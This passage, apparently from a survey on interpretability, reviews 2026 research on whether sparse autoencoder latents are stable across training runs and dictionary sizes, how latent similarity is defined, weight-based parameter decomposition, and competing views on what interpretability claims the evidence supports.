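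The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the decoder directions. An analyst could divide the Einstein latent's credit among its meta-latents, because sensitivity is linear in the direction, but the unexplained part could also receive a large amount of credit. A readable decomposition also doesn't prove that the model computes "Einstein" from these pieces. The researchers studied two language models, did not study very large SAEs, and say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

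In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested whether SAEs learn the same latents when only their random starting weights differ. They trained the SAEs on the same data in the same order, then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in another to maximize total similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same match and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

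Two SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42%. Among nine such Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one appeared in none of the others. Many unshared latents were still easy to interpret, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

Overlap fell with more latents and rose with longer training. It was also higher for SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents shared. The loss has many local minima, and Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK's abrupt selection rule may make this worse. They conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

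The 30% is a share of latents, not of credit. In the Pythia SAEs, the most frequently active latents tended to have matches in every other SAE, while the rarest tended to have none. Two SAEs could therefore have few latents in common, yet most of the credit on typical inputs could still go to those shared latents. The study didn't measure attribution, so the shared latents' portion of the credit could also be below 30%.

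### When are two latents the same feature?

These counts depend on the criterion for treating two latents as the same. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares three criteria, each of which can be written as a cosine similarity.

| Criterion | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Decoder similarity | the latents' directions |
| Activation similarity | when and how strongly the latents are active |
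| Causal similarity | how the model's output changes when each latent is ablated |

Decoder similarity and activation similarity can provably disagree completely, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. Suppose one SAE has a latent for commas and another has a latent for full stops, and both latents have the same direction as a general punctuation latent. Their decoder similarity is 1, but they are never active together, so their activation similarity is 0. Two latents with perpendicular directions that are always active in proportion to each other have a decoder similarity of 0 and an activation similarity of 1.

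The causal criterion is the most relevant to attribution. Gradient-times-activation credit approximates the effect of ablation, so the causal similarity of two latents for a single output is approximately the cosine between their credits across the dataset. In the model 2h₁ + h₂, if the latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1) are always equally active, their causal similarity is 1, even though their directions are perpendicular and the first gets twice the credit of the second.

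Suvorikova and colleagues also replace the yes-or-no match with a graded one. They weight each latent by its average squared activation and use optimal transport to distribute that weight over the latents of the other SAE. In SAEs for a tiny language model trained on children's stories, two latents both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". The method assigned 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight. The first latent therefore corresponds almost entirely to part of the second, which a one-to-one match can't represent.

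On three larger models, the weakest latents, which together had 10% of the total weight, accounted for 28–40% of the difference between SAEs trained from different random starts. The strongest latents, with half the weight, accounted for 16–29%. Disagreement is concentrated in latents that contribute little to the reconstruction. But these experiments used activation similarity, and a weak latent can still receive a high attribution score if the output is very sensitive to it.

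### Do larger SAEs recover stable features?

Peng and colleagues give a more optimistic account of why SAEs differ. If atomic features exist, a dictionary too small to hold them all should recover the most common ones, and a larger one should keep these and add rarer ones. They prove this for dictionaries with the right number of active features, provided the features' activations vary independently enough. A dictionary is certain to recover a feature that occurs often enough compared with the total frequency of the features that don't fit.

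The test of this prediction used two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for tasks such as search, and SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. In the 4,096-latent SAEs, about 73% of the directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. Principal components, which are the directions of greatest variation, matched in at most 15% of cases.

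These results are compatible with the low overlap that Paulo and Belrose found. Seventy-three per cent of 4,096 latents is about 3,000, or 2% of the number in the largest SAE. Most of a small SAE's latents can therefore persist as the dictionary grows, even if most of a large SAE's latents vary with the random initialization.

The theory also predicts that general features lost to splitting will return as the SAE grows. For example, an SAE with room for one latent mixes the concepts "pet", "dog" and "cat". With room for two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no latent is active on all pets. With room for three, it can learn each concept separately. If the model's sensitivities to "pet" and "dog" are 2 and 1, a text about a dog gives 3 units of credit to the "pet and dog" latent in the two-latent SAE, but 2 to "pet" and 1 to "dog" in the three-latent SAE.

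Peng and colleagues found this pattern for a latent that detects the prefix "a". It was active on 96% of inputs starting with "ab" in an SAE with 512 latents, 24% in one with 2,048 and 95% in one with 131,072. The drop disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones, so the main cause was probably too strict a limit on active latents.

The theorem's guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of features it guarantees grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size, although simulated SAEs recovered far more. The experiments also didn't cover the residual streams of models that generate text, where researchers usually assign credit to latents. And two directions matched at a cosine of 0.7 can still differ in the part that the output depends on, so sensitivity can change a lot between them.

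### Decomposing weights instead of activations

Dictionary learning usually uses only activations, so two networks with the same activations at a layer would get the same dictionary even if they used those activations differently. *Parameter decomposition* instead divides up the network's weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) applied it to a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model.

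They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Subcomponent i computes the coefficient vᵢ · h and writes the result along uᵢ. For an output with sensitivity g, its credit is (g · uᵢ)(vᵢ · h), the usual product of sensitivity and coefficient. Each subcomponent has its own vᵢ as well as its own uᵢ, so once the decomposition is fixed, its credit doesn't depend on the other subcomponents.

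The algebra alone doesn't fix the decomposition, because a matrix can be written as a sum of such pieces in infinitely many ways. Training narrows the choice by favoring decompositions in which only a few subcomponents matter on each input. The model must still give nearly the same output when the training procedure removes any combination of the others, wholly or in part, including combinations selected to disrupt the output as much as possible.

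This requirement discourages splitting. Suppose one piece of the network writes 10 units on all punctuation, and a decomposition replaces it with five narrow pieces, each labelled as necessary on only one kind of mark. The pieces have no threshold that switches them off, so all five respond to a comma. If the test leaves two of the pieces labelled unnecessary in place along with the necessary one, the network writes 30 units instead of 10, and training penalises the error.

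Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times the original number of available subcomponents. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and accuracy and sparsity hardly changed. By contrast, the number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. They report the same pattern in every model they have decomposed, including toy models whose mechanisms they already knew.

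The subcomponents didn't follow all the divisions in the architecture. In one attention layer, every subcomponent for queries and keys, the two quantities that determine attention, spanned more than one head. Heads are privileged in that each computes its attention pattern separately, but several of the model's behaviours also spanned more than one head.

A constant count is the best evidence so far against unlimited splitting, but two runs could each find 7,000 subcomponents and still find different ones. The model is very small by current standards. Bushnaq and colleagues call their subcomponents candidates for the network's true mechanisms, but say this assumes that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

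### Four positions

Researchers draw different conclusions from this evidence. Some believe true units exist and better methods will find them. Peng and colleagues recommend larger SAEs with a well-chosen sparsity, while Bushnaq and colleagues recommend working with weights. The main objection is that small changes in training lead current methods to give different units. Peng and colleagues reply that an incomplete dictionary should vary in its rarer features even if the atomic features are fixed. This explanation is reasonable, but it needs to be tested on the language models where Paulo and Belrose measured the variation.

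Others would choose the basis to suit the task. Leask and colleagues suggest training SAEs of several sizes and using whichever works best. For example, an analyst who wants to remove a concept might choose the dictionary that requires the fewest ablations. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) object that success on a test task can come from features that fail elsewhere. They cite classifiers built on SAE latents, which lost accuracy when the data changed. A supporter of this approach can answer that researchers should test under the new conditions, but they can't do so for conditions that nobody has anticipated.

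Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers claim only what would remain true under any change that leaves their evidence the same. For instance, an autoencoder's reconstruction error stays the same if an analyst applies any invertible function to its codes and undoes it in the decoder. A sparsity penalty rules out many of these functions, but not necessarily all. How many researchers need to rule out depends on the task.

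| Task | What the evidence must determine |
|---|---|
| Classify inputs with a linear boundary | the activations, up to an invertible linear map and a shift |
| Steer a concept | the subspace that belongs to the concept |
| Edit one piece of knowledge | each feature, up to order and scale |

Assigning credit to a single latent belongs in the last row, because mixing latents changes their credits but reordering or rescaling them doesn't. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half were worded in a way that could suggest more than the evidence supported.

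Many methods work without such guarantees. Steering can make a model refuse requests, for example, and concepts extracted from a chess program have improved the play of grandmasters. Joshi and colleagues still see a use for guarantees, because edits to a model sometimes stop working when a question is rephrased, and researchers with a guarantee know which assumption to check. But the guarantees depend on the data. One method they describe can separate sentiment from topic only if the data contain cases where one changes without the other. Without such cases, an analyst can at most assign credit to the two together.

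Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, start from the user instead of the evidence. They define interpretability by four symmetries, or properties that must survive a change of description:

- A user can predict the model's outputs after translating its inputs into familiar terms.
- A smaller description keeps all the information needed for the task.
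- The model's concepts apply to the same objects as the user's concepts.
- The model belongs to a class, such as linear models, that the user can reason about.

Attribution to raw inputs such as pixels doesn't meet this definition because it doesn't guarantee a smaller description that is sufficient for the task. SAEs don't meet it either, because the rest of the network can combine their latents in arbitrary ways.

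Joshi and colleagues object that the definition doesn't explain how breaking a symmetry leads to a practical failure. They also warn that human concepts may leave out structure that affects the model's behaviour. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, partly answer the first objection by turning symmetries into constraints that researchers can measure or build into a model. They derive the symmetries from premises about a particular user, so different premises give different theories. The second objection remains, because the premises still begin with the user's vocabulary. A designer can train a new model to use that vocabulary, and the architecture then singles out the user's concepts as a basis. If a model has already been trained without these constraints, researchers can use the theory to measure how far it departs from the user's concepts,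 but this doesn't make those concepts a basis that the model itself singles out.
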